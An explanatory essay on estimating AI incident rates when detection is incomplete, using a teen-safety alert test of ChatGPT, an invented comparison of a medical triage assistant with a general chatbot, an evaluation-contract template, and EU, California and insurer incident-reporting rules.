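A small error in f can make this estimate very wrong when the event is rare. In the 0.1% row of the table, the flagged share is 0.109%, and the formula correctly gives 0.01%. If the operator believed that f was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would get 0.021%, about twice the true value. Having experts read a random sample of the flagged conversations is usually better, because it measures directly how many flags are real. But experts also disagree. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

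To measure what a detector misses, researchers have to plant known cases or read conversations it didn't flag. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the non-profit Common Sense Media in October 2026, used planted cases. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent account received an alert. If 13 accounts are treated as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an alert is about 21%.

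OpenAI disputes that the tests reflect how the system works. A spokesperson said that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations received alerts. If both are right, the chance of detection depends on the age of the account, and the 21% applies only to new accounts.

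The same day, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. It gave useful exposure figures, putting average use at under 15 minutes a day and the share who use it for more than three hours without a break at under 2%. OpenAI also said that nearly half of users who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the conversation within five minutes. That doesn't show that the reminder works, because many might have stopped anyway.

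### A medical triage assistant and a general chatbot

The following invented comparison uses the kinds of information that two operators could realistically collect. A health service offers a triage assistant, which advises patients how urgently they need care. A company offers a general chatbot, which people also ask about their symptoms. An incident is an answer that tells somebody to wait when the symptoms they describe need urgent treatment, or an equally serious error on another subject.

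| | Triage assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2 million | 500 million |
| Recorded incidents | 12 | 900 |
| Medical share of conversations | 100% | 8% |
| Medical share of recorded incidents | 100% | 70% |
| Detection probability | 60% | 5% |

The question is which of them is safer for somebody with a medical problem. The analyst first drops the chatbot's non-medical use, which leaves 630 incidents in 40 million conversations, and then divides both counts by the detection probability:

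| Incidents per million conversations | Triage assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, all use | 12 / 2 = 6 | 900 / 500 = 1.8 |
| Recorded, medical use | 12 / 2 = 6 | 630 / 40 = 15.75 |
| Corrected for detection, medical use | 20 / 2 = 10 | 12,600 / 40 = 315 |

On medical questions, the chatbot has a higher rate than the triage assistant, by a factor of more than 30 after correcting for detection. The crude rates make the triage assistant look more than three times as dangerous as the chatbot.

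Most of that factor comes from the detection probabilities, so the analyst needs evidence for them. One way to estimate them is to find incidents independently and check how many were already on record. Suppose hospitals identify 100 patients whom the chatbot wrongly told to wait, and the company had a record of 5 of them. That gives the 5%, but the 95% interval for 5 out of 100 runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the chatbot's corrected rate could be from about 140 to 960 per million. The estimate also assumes that patients who reach a hospital are no more likely than others to have complained to the company.

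Detection rates can be far higher where many people report the same kind of event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft entered the US aviation authority's records. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

The analyst can also calculate how wrong the ratio of the two products' detection probabilities would have to be to change the ranking. On medical use, the chatbot's recorded rate is 2.6 times the triage assistant's (15.75 / 6), so their true rates would be equal if the chatbot's detection probability were also 2.6 times the triage assistant's, rather than a twelfth of it as in the example.

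Even if the chatbot's operator recorded every incident, the most favourable assumption for the chatbot, its rate would be 15.75 per million, above the triage assistant's 10. But the triage assistant's rate is based on 12 incidents, and its exact 95% interval is 5.2 to 17.5. If its true rate were also 15.75, there would be a 6% chance of recording 12 incidents or fewer. By this test, the data therefore do not settle which system has the higher rate if the chatbot's detection probability is above about 90%.

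Nobody would expect a general chatbot to catch 90% of its errors, and a modest audit could rule that figure out. Doctors reading a random 20,000 of its medical conversations would expect to find about 6 incidents if the rate were 315 per million, and about 0.3 if it were 15.75 per million. Finding two or more would be good evidence that the company's record is missing most incidents.

Several differences between the products remain uncontrolled:

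- **Users.** The health service's patients may describe their symptoms more fully, or may already have spoken to a nurse.
- **Medical mix.** "Medical" is a broad stratum. If only a quarter of the chatbot's medical conversations described symptoms that could be urgent, its rate per such conversation would be 1,260 per million. The triage assistant's rate would rise much less, since most of its users have symptoms to describe.
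- **False reports.** Some of the 630 reports may be mistaken. If half were, and all 12 of the triage assistant's were real, the chatbot's rate would fall to about 158.
- **What happens next.** A nurse may phone the triage assistant's patients and correct a wrong answer. The definition used here counts the answer anyway, so the figures don't show how many patients came to harm.
- **Versions.** The chatbot's maker may have changed the model several times during the year.

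None of these seems likely to explain a factor of 30 by itself, and the second would probably increase it. So if the detection estimates are roughly right, the triage assistant is very probably safer for medical questions, though how much safer is much less certain.

If the 5% detection rate applies to every topic, the chatbot's corrected rate across all its use is 36 incidents per million, compared with 10 for the triage assistant. The chatbot's total is 18,000 incidents, compared with the triage assistant's 20. Neither comparison shows whether the health service's patients would do better with the chatbot.

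### Writing the comparison down

Most of these assumptions would disappear if the health service published only "10 against 315". The evaluation contract that Lin and colleagues proposed in September 2026 is a way to keep them attached to the result. Besides the claim, it has five requirements, each meant to prevent one kind of mismatch between evidence and claim. For the triage example, it could look like this:

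| Requirement | Entry for the triage comparison |
|---|---|
| Claim | For people with medical questions, the triage assistant gives fewer dangerous answers per conversation than the general chatbot. |
| Construct: does the outcome represent the capability? | An incident is advice to wait when the symptoms described need urgent treatment. Unnecessary trips to hospital don't count, so the result doesn't cover excessive caution. |
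| Exposure: what are the opportunities? | Medical conversations: 2 million and 40 million. The number with potentially urgent symptoms is unknown. |
| Domain: where does the claim apply? | Each product's present users, software and safeguards, over one year. The claim doesn't extend to non-medical use or to either product without its safeguards. |
| Capture: how do incidents enter the record? | Clinical follow-up for the triage assistant (60% detected), and user complaints for the chatbot (5%, from a check against hospital cases). |
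| Governance: who controls the data and the comparison? | Each operator supplies its own counts. An outside analyst chose the definition and can read a random sample of conversations from both products. |

A marketing department would be most tempted to cut the fourth row. Without that row, a reader could take the comparison as evidence about the two underlying models, which might be the same.

The contract also addresses a problem with data access. A chatbot's operator has the best data on it but also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude operators, because serious evaluation would often be impossible without them. They recommend disclosing definitions and methods, along with outside audits, independent replication and controlled access to data. In the triage example, the random sample matters most, because outsiders can't check the 5% from recorded incidents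 alone.

As a reporting template, the contract does not require an interval or the assumptions that would change the ranking. The triage comparison therefore needs another line: "The chatbot's medical rate is 315 per million, or 140 to 960 allowing for uncertainty in detection. The ranking is uncertain if the chatbot's operator detects more than about 90% of incidents." Lin and colleagues describe their proposal as conceptual and leave specific protocols to others, so this addition is consistent with it. They also recommend deciding what to log before a product launches, because an operator may be unable to recover missing exposure data later. For example, the chatbot's operator could not count conversations about urgent symptoms after deleting them.

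### What the law collects

Reporting laws could supply some of the missing data. According to the 2026 version of Wei and Heim's paper, four jurisdictions had adopted incident-reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents", including deaths and serious harm to health, to national regulators. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A separate article requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

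California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state and creates a channel for reports from the public. The law targets catastrophic risks, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury. Under the law as enacted, a report includes the incident's date, a short description of it, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

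Neither law requires incident reports to include exposure data, so regulators will receive incident counts without the number of conversations or actions needed to calculate rates. NHTSA similarly receives crash reports without mileage.

The laws would not require reports of the same incidents for the two invented products. The AI Act treats systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, so Article 73 could apply to the triage assistant. A general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms would probably not be high-risk, although the company behind its model might have to report to the AI Office. An official European record could therefore contain more incidents from the safer product than from the other. Hardly any incidents from either would be reported under SB 53, because bad advice to one patient is far below its threshold.

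A duty to report usage would help, but it would not solve the problem of undetected incidents. Wei and Heim note that some developers have no channel through which users can report harm, and a company can't report incidents it doesn't know about. They also found that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reporting. A regulator that wants to compare incident rates may need one system for enforcement and a separate, confidential one for learning.

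Insurers may be the first to collect data on both incidents and exposure from the same customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they build a shared incident database from public sources and their policyholders' records, and work with model providers to track how much each policyholder uses AI. The indices in that report could not match incidents to exposure in this way. The insurers' data would cover only insured businesses, though, so it would leave out most of the people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home.
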